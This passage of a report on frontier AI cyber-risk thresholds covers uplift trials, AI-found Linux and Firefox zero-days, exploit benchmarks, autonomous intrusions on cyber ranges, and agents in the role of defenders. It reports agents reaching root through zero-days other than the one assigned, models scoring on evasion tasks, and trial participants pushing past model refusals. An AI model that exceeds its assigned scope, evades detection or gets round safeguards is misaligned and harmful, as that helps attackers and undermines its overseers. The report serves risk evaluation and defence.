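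Comparing a model with a rival's is still a reasonable way to estimate what one release will change. But the comparison cannot show that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. To show that, a developer would have to report the 8% as well as the 2 points.

### "Meaningful", "material" and "significant"

Even if developers agreed on a baseline, they would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. Microsoft's thresholds require "meaningful" uplift, Amazon's "material" and Google DeepMind's "sufficient", but none of the companies quantifies its term. Under such wording, one developer could call the 6-point increase in the example meaningful because it quadruples the novice's chances, while another could disagree because the novice still fails 92% of the time.

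The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that wrote most of these thresholds, concedes that developers must still use judgement about what level of uplift is acceptable or calls for further action, and that this may make it difficult to compare standards across companies. It suggests that the industry should agree on what "significant" means. Jackson and colleagues consider qualifiers such as "significant" inadequate for critical decisions about development and release, and warn that definitions this flexible could let the thresholds shift as models improve.

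The threshold in OpenAI's 2023 draft, a more than twofold gain in productivity on key hacking tasks, would have been easier to check than "meaningful", but the result would depend on which tasks OpenAI considers "key", what the baseline is and who the operators are. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours, ten of which are spent writing deceptive emails. A model that makes the writing five times faster passes the threshold on that task, but the whole operation still takes 92 hours, a speed-up of less than 1.1 times.

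Magic still uses a ratio, and its threshold is met when an expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure falls by at least a factor of ten. This is a much larger change than OpenAI's doubling, and it concerns a different attacker. Neither company's number would help Amazon decide whether a moderately skilled person has received "material" help.

### Trials with people

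The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare the results. Researchers have run few such trials of offensive hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the British government's AI Security Institute commissioned. Researchers at the research organisation RAND tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants, chosen at random, had AI tools, and the other half had no AI access. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

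The trial found little evidence that the models helped people complete a whole attack. Most of the estimated uplifts across its three attack chains were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as the model helping novices get started by giving them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both.

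Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they exclude everyone who gave up. Taken at face value, only the novices' speed-up would meet OpenAI's abandoned threshold, so even a precise threshold needs to specify the type of user.

The models may have helped despite the lack of statistical significance. In the invented example, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 6% to 8% would take about 2,500 in each group. A developer that uses existing models as its baseline is therefore looking for a much smaller effect, which a trial of affordable size is much less likely to detect.

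The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold usually wants to know what it could do without safeguards, which could be more.

Two smaller projects followed people using AI in hacking competitions, but neither replaces a randomised trial:

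- *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded participants' conversations with an AI assistant during a live 24-hour contest. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges. This design lets them compare people using AI with AI working alone, but the uplift depends on how the same kind of people would do without AI.
- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice for almost a year and compared this person's results with those of competition entrants. One person's progress can show that something is possible, but not how often other novices would manage it.

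Researchers have studied uplift more often in chemical, biological and related risks than in hacking. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with human participants since 2023. Several found no significant uplift, while others reported large gains, including a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy among 57 novices on computer-based tasks. These results cannot be applied to hacking, but they show how much uplift estimates can vary with the task, the model and the study design.

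### What tests of models and novices miss

Developers usually test the model by itself, because a CTF task costs much less than a trial with hundreds of people. Such a test cannot show uplift to a novice, because it doesn't measure how novices perform with or without the model. The testers also give the model a clear goal and the right hacking tools, whereas a novice may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the answer or be unable to carry out a correct instruction. Even with perfect advice, a novice who carries out each step of a five-step attack correctly 60% of the time would complete the whole attack only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

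Models score well on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices, found no significant benefit from AI in laboratory work that modelled part of the process of making a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

In hacking, the model can increasingly do the practical work too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, on the challenges from the RAND trial. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the RAND trial had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. The researchers testing Claude Code used simple prompts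 with almost no hacking knowledge, and intervened only a little, when a process got stuck.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but the retest included no novices, so it did not measure how many would succeed. The targets had no active defenders, and one model saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to a system. Still, the result makes the trial's small uplifts a poor guide to current risk. When an agent can do all the steps, testing the model alone better indicates what a novice can achieve, although measuring uplift would still require a baseline.

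Testing only novices can understate what an expert gains. If a challenge is so hard that novices fail with or without the model, their measured uplift is zero. An expert might use the same model to go from four to 16 working exploits a year by breaking the problem into parts, spotting bad answers and supplying the step that the model gets wrong. An easier challenge may not reveal this gain either if the expert would have solved it without the model.

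It is still uncertain whether AI helps novices or experienced hackers more. The RAND trial gave weak evidence that novices gained most, while a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggested that experienced teams did. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in skill or motivation. The RAND and Hack The Box results may also both be right, if chatbots help beginners with simple tasks but people who know how to direct agents still get more out of them on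 difficult tasks.

If a threshold doesn't specify the user's skill level, the developer has to choose one. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets has to do so for a novice or for an expert. They warn that developers may underestimate risk if they test without experts. The Frontier Model Forum partly defends concentrating on novices, on the grounds that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from these tools and may pay more attention to international norms. But it acknowledges that such groups may be able to do the most harm.

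## Finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities

Six of the eight developers with a cyber threshold mention the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities. One reason is that patching, the most basic defence, does not work against a zero-day. If the engineering firm's gateway had contained one, the firm would have had no patch to install and would have had to notice the intruders once they were inside. The flaw would have exposed every other organisation that used the same gateway.

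Zero-days have also been scarce, because few people can find and exploit them. The hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 respectively for a single exploit that turns an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). A model that did this work cheaply would give zero-day exploits to many attackers who have lacked the money or skill to get them. Finding an unknown flaw is also good evidence of a model's skill, since the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had described.

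### From a flaw to an attack

In October 2026, OpenAI used a system of AI agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and decides what each user may do. Help Net Security reports that the agents first picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Within 12 hours of searching that code, they had listed 2,308 possible flaws. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and reproduced 1,724 (75%) in 30 hours.

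A confirmed flaw may only crash the computer, so an attacker still has to build an exploit. The agents produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine (root access). Some of these used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

Some targets require an attacker to chain several flaws. A browser, for instance, runs web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over a page needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes a browser exploit in which its model Claude Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities. Finally, the attacker has to use the exploit on a real target before the owner installs a patch. OpenAI stopped before that stage and had its agents write patches.

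The table shows which stages each threshold requires. It leaves out other ways of reaching the same level, such as automating a whole intrusion. It has no column for confirming a flaw because a working exploit already confirms it. Google DeepMind and G42 do not mention any of these stages.

| Threshold | Find the flaw | Build a working exploit | Chain several | Beat the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
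| OpenAI High | Yes, but it need not be a zero-day | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI Critical | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes, as an example | Yes, as an example | Yes, as an example | – |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Yes | Yes, reliably | – | Yes |
| Microsoft High | Yes, as an example | Yes, as an example | Yes, as an example | – |
| Microsoft Critical | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon Critical | Yes | Yes, automatically | – | – |
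| Magic Critical | Yes, at a tenth of the cost | – | – | – |

Only Meta's threshold requires the model to find and exploit the flaw before defenders can find and patch it. This difference could matter a lot. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, maintainers had already fixed 61 of the 948 Linux flaws, and people were publicly discussing another 299. That leaves 588, the number NDTV gives as previously unknown. Other people had found about 38% of the flaws, and those flaws would be weak evidence that a model had reached Meta's threshold.

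Magic's cost clause is much less demanding in this respect, because a model could satisfy it by making zero-days cheaper to find, even if it built no exploits. However, Magic also requires the model to be effective in real attacks.

### Which clauses a tester could measure

OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to produce zero-day exploits on its own. The exploits must be "of all severity levels" and work in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

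Software vendors rate flaws by severity, often from low to critical. OpenAI's first clause presumably means that the model's findings must extend to the most severe flaws, though read literally it would exclude a model that found the most severe flaws but no trivial ones. To check this, a tester could ask the vendor to rate each finding, so that the developer does not grade its own model.

OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many". It could make the term easy to measure by, for example, naming 20 systems in advance and setting the limit at ten. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the discoveries it described came from one browser, one operating system and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The later work on Firefox and the Linux kernel makes "many" easier to defend for GPT-6 Cyber, the security model that OpenAI built from Astra.

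A tester can specify "hardened" by fixing the software version and the protections in use. The main Linux run used a standard desktop system with its usual protections. OpenAI also tried an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google bounty programme whose kernel is hardened and exposes less code to attackers. In 112 hours, the agents built 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, compared with about $1,280 each in the main run. Hardening seems to have raised the cost per exploit by only about a fifth, although the second run was far smaller and the agents may have found the cheapest flaws first. Google's programme had accepted 26 such exploits in 2026.

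The clause on human intervention is harder to apply. People chose the target and designed the system of agents. They also reviewed an early run in which the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and found that 20 of these had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. A researcher has to treat those 20 as errors, but they would have served an attacker's purpose. The Linux run may well qualify if only help with an individual exploit counts as intervention, but hardly any model will ever qualify if designing and correcting the system also counts.

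None of these clauses specifies how many attempts a model gets, which can change the result. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a Linux flaw that he already knew about. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. At that rate, the model has an 8% chance of finding the flaw in one run and about a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 50 runs, if the runs are independent (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). A developer that wants a repeatable threshold has to specify the number of attempts as well as the task.

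#### Time, price and cost

Meta and Magic come closer to specifying a budget. Meta bases its zero-day threshold on a month of work by an expert team and the black-market price of an exploit, while Magic uses a tenfold reduction in an expert's costs.

A tester could measure Meta's one-month standard directly by giving a team and a model the same software and comparing what each finds. This would be expensive, and one month of one team's work is a small sample, since good researchers can spend weeks on a program and find nothing. Black-market prices are largely secret, so a tester would probably have to use public bounties instead. Price is also a flawed measure because if models make exploits plentiful, the price should fall, and a model's exploits would then look less dangerous just as they were spreading. Meta could avoid this by using prices from a fixed date.

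The table roughly applies Magic's test to the Linux runs. It divides what OpenAI spent on API credits, which pay for use of its models, by the number of exploits and compares the result with the two contest prizes. The July figures, for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, come from ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

| What is counted | Cost per exploit | Times cheaper than $20,000 | Times cheaper than $70,000 |
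|---|---|---|---|
| All 948 flaws, October | $1,280 | 16 | 55 |
| Only the 588 previously unknown flaws | $2,060 | 9.7 | 34 |
| 21 exploits on the hardened kernel | $1,570 | 13 | 45 |
| 166 exploits by GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $3,090 | 6.5 | 23 |

Magic's factor of ten is within this range. If only zero-days count, as Magic's wording implies, the October model falls just short of the limit when compared with the smaller prize and easily exceeds it when compared with the larger one. If the baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost per exploit fell by a factor of only 2.4 in three months, well short of the limit.

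A prize is also a poor measure of an expert's cost, because a contest may pay much more or less than the work is worth. For the AI system, the cost of API credits leaves out the salaries of the people who built it and reviewed its output. OpenAI regards its figures as an upper limit and expects better tools to lower the cost, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026).

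### What the benchmarks test

Benchmark developers usually need to know which flaws are present so that they can grade a model's answers automatically. Benchmarks therefore consist mostly of known vulnerabilities, while most of the thresholds concern unknown ones.

In CyberGym, a model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. This tests whether a model can confirm a flaw, not whether it can take over a computer. In CVE-Bench, a model attacks web applications with serious flaws and succeeds if it achieves one of several set results, such as reading a private database or logging in as an administrator. Testers can withhold the description of the flaw to imitate a zero-day, but the model may have read about the flaw during training.

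ExploitBench tests the next stage, turning a known vulnerability into an exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built an internal version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Success meant arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program the attacker chooses. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also used two zero-days in an exploit chain, although the test did not require any.

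*ExploitGym* tests whether AI models can exploit vulnerabilities with different protections switched on, so researchers can see how much each protection helps. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the vulnerabilities in the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. The models still had some success against widely used defences.

The table gives the latest scores, which OpenAI measured itself. They appear in OpenAI's account of Astra, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

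| Benchmark | Latest score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Astra, 100% | – |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Cyber, 48.5% | GPT-5.6 Cyber, 32.1% |
| RemoteExploitBench | GPT-6 Cyber, 95% | Astra refused every task |
| Web penetration testing | GPT-6 Cyber, 40.3% recall | Astra, 32% recall |

The last benchmark comes closest to measuring discovery because it measures recall, the share of the flaws present that a model finds. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task on RemoteExploitBench, which implies that the benchmark had about 20 tasks, each worth five percentage points. Astra's refusals on RemoteExploitBench are evidence about its safeguards but not its skill.

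### What models have found in real software

Discoveries in real software are better evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold, because nobody knew about the vulnerabilities beforehand. They are also harder for outsiders to check, since publishing the details would help attackers.

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a zero-day in Linux's file-sharing server by giving o3 the code, without any tools or agents. Linux developers accepted a patch, so the flaw was real. But o3 only pointed to the flaw, and a person checked the answer.

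Mythos Preview did more of the work by itself. Anthropic reports that it found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also wrote an exploit for running code remotely on FreeBSD and exploits for gaining root access on Linux. The OpenBSD flaw now has a patch, which is some outside confirmation of that finding. The claims about a browser exploit chain and the model's degree of autonomy rest on Anthropic's own account.

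OpenAI describes two attacks that Astra built in expert-led assessments. In one, it compromised a hardened browser, so that opening a single HTML file let the attacker run commands on the computer. In the other, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to root. OpenAI did not name either product. It also did not say how much the experts guided the model, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the tests match the phrase "without human intervention".

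The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on November 5, is stronger but uneven. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, classified all of them as high severity. Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI's researchers with several flaws, according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that over 60 were fixed. An outside party with its own reputation to protect has therefore confirmed that the flaws exist and are serious. Mozilla had also already used several generations of earlier models to harden Firefox, which makes the finding more impressive.

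OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* presents the 948 Linux flaws. Maintainers' patches and public discussion suggest that many of them are real. The exploits have less independent support, because OpenAI's own staff reviewed them. The paper also reports ten exploitation techniques that were new to outside experts, whom OpenAI has not named. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited so far. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* described the research as reading like guerrilla marketing for a model about to launch, but said the results should not be ignored.

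A smaller test bears more directly on critical infrastructure. Dragos, an industrial security company, put one of OpenAI's security models in a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The confirmation comes from Dragos, which is separate from OpenAI but was a partner in the tests.

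### From vulnerabilities to harm

The number of vulnerabilities found is, by itself, a poor measure of harm. The Linux flaws require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, and Infobae notes that they do not give anyone entry from the internet. In the engineering-firm case, such a flaw would have helped the group only after it had got into the gateway and needed administrator access. The flaw would be much more dangerous on a shared server where strangers routinely have accounts, or if the attacker also had the browser exploit.

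Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), half of the flaws that Google's researchers thought AI had found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low, against 28% and 69% for the others, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. So the AI-found flaws included a smaller share of trivial ones, but apparently not a larger share of the most dangerous ones. The researchers attribute much of the difference to people often pointing these systems at sensitive code.

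Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google's researchers saw exploitation of only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. For any one flaw, the harm depends heavily on timing:

days of exposure = day the owner installs the patch − day an attacker has a working exploit.

Faster discovery by defenders is of little use to a firm that patches slowly. Suppose a maintainer finds a flaw on day 0 and publishes a patch on day 10, and a firm installs it on day 70. An attacker who studies the patch and builds an exploit in four days can attack the firm for 56 days. An attacker with a model as good as the maintainer's might find the flaw independently on day 5 and have 65 days. If the firm had installed the patch by day 12, the first attacker would have had no time and the second at most a week.

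#### Why defenders might gain most

A maintainer has to fix a flaw only once to remove it from every future copy of the software. Companies can also give trusted defenders early access to strong models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* sets out a plan to do this before attackers use AI at scale. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only through its programme for vetted security professionals.

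The Firefox and Linux results lend this view some support. Mozilla shipped fixes to millions of users, and OpenAI sent Linux maintainers candidate patches along with its bug reports. The 38% overlap on Linux is also encouraging, because if independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, each flaw that defenders fix has a fair chance of being one an attacker would have used.

But the same results suggest that many flaws remain. The October model exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, despite three months of hardening. A stronger model can evidently find many flaws that a weaker one missed. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on getting each new generation of models first and keeping it from attackers until users have installed the fixes.

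#### Why attackers might gain first

Finding flaws is now faster than dealing with them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the company's programme for open-source software, states that AI models produce many false positives, which can add to maintainers' already overwhelming backlog. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits therefore check every report before a maintainer sees it. Even with that help, by early November OpenAI had disclosed only 304 critical Linux findings, and maintainers still had to review the patches.

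Disclosure also gives attackers information they can use to build exploits. An AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws that are already public, like this one, and that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits faster. ExploitBench measures much the same skill. A threshold that mentions only zero-days does not cover this skill, but OpenAI's High level does, because it requires only that the vulnerabilities be operationally relevant.

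Sometimes there is no patch to study or install. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* reports an exploit circulating before the flaw had an official identifier or a fix, though nobody had yet reported an attack using it.

There is less evidence that attackers are using AI to find zero-days. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI has "almost certainly" increased zero-day discovery, according to ENTER.CO, but that includes discovery by defenders. Google recorded only a modest rise in zero-day attacks. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that models may not yet be good enough at finding important zero-days, or that states and brokers may be finding them without disclosing them. He considered the second explanation less likely. He was speaking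 before the Firefox and Linux results, which make the first explanation much harder to accept for the strongest models, though attackers may not have had access to those models.

The gains so far seem to go to whoever acts fastest after a discovery. A browser maker that can update millions of users automatically benefits when a model finds 81 serious flaws. A firm that takes two months to patch its gateway may be worse off, because attackers can use each fix it has not installed to find the flaw. After the Linux run, OpenAI advised assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system already has root access.

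## Carrying out a multi-stage intrusion without human help

An exploit may give an attacker control of only one machine. The criminals in the engineering-firm case still had to get from the gateway to the drawings, and a person normally makes the decisions along the way. Developers worry about a model that can make those decisions alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, attacks that need people are limited by the skill and availability of the people involved, but a fully autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets at once.

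### What full automation requires

"End-to-end" means the whole kill chain. Meta's Cyber 1 scenario, for example, includes getting into the company's network, so a model that starts with a working password skips the first stage.

Even an intrusion "without human intervention" requires someone to choose a target and start the model. OpenAI's announcement of Astra's Critical rating did not specify how much its experts had guided the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, states that they gave it a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. This is a sensible interpretation of "without human intervention", and another developer could copy it.

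Under the second clause of OpenAI's Critical threshold, the model is "given only a high level desired goal". A tester's first instruction could therefore be to steal the engineering firm's drawings, but it could not mention the gateway, the technician's password or the order of the steps.

A model can also automate part of an attack. Suppose an intrusion takes a criminal 100 hours. If a model does 90 hours of the work, the criminal can carry out ten intrusions in the time that one used to take. If it does 98, the criminal can carry out 50. Neither model meets a strict test of full automation, but both provide much of the increase in scale that worries the forum. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Jackson and colleagues.

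The kind of human work that remains also matters. If the last ten hours require a rare expert, the number of experts still limits the number of attacks, whereas almost anyone can spend those hours approving the model's suggestions. Meta's scenario requires "complete" automation, so it would not cover either case. Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's High level do not strictly require automation and could cover both.

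### What counts as a hardened target

The thresholds that refer to automated attacks describe very different targets.

| Threshold | Target | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Reasonably hardened" | Which protections are reasonable |
| OpenAI Critical | "Hardened" | How much stronger this is than "reasonably hardened" |
| Meta Cyber 1 | A company-sized network, fully patched, with multi-factor authentication | Whether anyone is watching for intruders |
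| G42 | "Unsecured or secured" | How much damage would be critical |

Suppose the engineering firm installs every patch and asks staff for a second proof of identity, but nobody reads the security alerts. The firm would match the examples in Meta's threshold. Meta's fuller scenario also mentions "state of the art" practice, which might require a team that can spot an intruder and disconnect a machine at night. OpenAI could reasonably call the firm hardened, reasonably hardened or neither. The firm's protections would not matter under G42's framework.

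The forum suggests that the industry should agree on what "state of the art" security is, but no shared standard exists yet, which makes the test results for Astra hard to compare. OpenAI reported that the model had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two statements may well be compatible, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does not define "fully hardened", so a reader cannot tell how its standard differs from OpenAI's.

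Small differences in configuration can change a test's result. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra took over a browser's JavaScript engine while the browser's sandbox was off, so the attack would have been incomplete under ordinary settings. In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts changed the target but gave Astra no technical help, so the second result is still good evidence of autonomous work. The second result should count rather than the first, because the first target was less protected than the testers had intended.

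These tests concerned single products. A company can run a fully patched browser on a network where every employee has administrator rights, so a developer would need to define a hardened network separately. It could specify how soon patches must be installed, which accounts need two-factor authentication, what the monitoring software must record and how quickly someone must respond. It could also refer to an existing scheme, such as Britain's Cyber Essentials. That scheme is meant to protect organisations against common online threats, so it might define "reasonably hardened", though it would hardly be enough to define "hardened".

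### Why long attacks are difficult

A model that is good at each step of an attack can still be bad at the whole. If every step has the same probability of success, *p*, and the model has one attempt at each, then

P(whole attack succeeds) = *p*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps. The table uses 32 steps, the length of the best-known test. The last column assumes that the model may try each step a second time and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

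| Success rate per attempt | Whole attack, one attempt per step | Whole attack, two attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

When each step has a 95% chance of success, a single retry makes an attack that usually fails likely to succeed. Alternative routes have a similar effect. If the model has two independent ways to reach the file server and each works 80% of the time, at least one works 96% of the time.

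Real attempts are not independent, however. A model that fails because it mistyped a command will probably succeed the next time, but one that cannot work out an encryption scheme may fail in the same way 20 times. Success at one step can also make later steps easier, since one administrator's password may open several machines.

Retries are also riskier when a defender is watching. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the defender, who then ends the attack, 32 attempts go unnoticed about 72% of the time and 64 attempts about 53%. The formula shows why small gains in reliability matter so much, but testers have to run long attacks to learn how often a model completes them.

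### "The Last Ones"

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that includes reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's agent, described in the same paper, had a standard design and the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

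AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the range. The model starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the break-in at the gateway.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

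| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and six out of ten with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 as two out of ten, and the change from two to three is little evidence about the model's ability.

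The results suggest that some steps are much harder than others. If all 32 were equally difficult and each run stopped at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would complete about two attacks in ten, and one averaging 22 would complete about five. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, completed none, and the first version of Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, completed three. With so few runs, the shortfall could be chance, but it is what one would expect if models tended to get stuck at the same few steps.

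AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Because versions that share a name can perform this differently, a developer that tests an early version may underestimate the one it releases.

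*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as significantly behind the strongest American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. But Moonshot has since published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that has completed the whole range, and Moonshot cannot withdraw it. Another open model, GLM-5.2, got as far in the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

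#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra appears to have no published result on "The Last Ones". AISI had announced none on its blog by late October 2026, and OpenAI reports none in its account of Astra's cyber tests. The closest substitute is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attacks in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

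Irregular also tested narrower skills. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evasion, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra therefore seems much better at carrying out long attacks but hardly better at evasion, a skill that would matter most against a company with active defenders.

### Adding defenders

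AISI's ranges have had no defenders or defensive software, and they don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI has announced that it is adding active defences, partly because undefended ranges are becoming too easy for the strongest models, which makes those models hard to compare.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The researchers first ran an attacking agent on networks without defenders, where it captured between 41% and 100% of its targets, depending on the type of range. They then added defending agents that could secure machines, look for intruders and respond during the attack.

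On two test networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none when it faced the most effective defence. On a military-style network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender but none when a defender was present. In a simulated business, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%, but did not stop the intrusion.

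A smaller defending model did worse on the business network, although it detected the attacker ten times faster. It failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker gained control of 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

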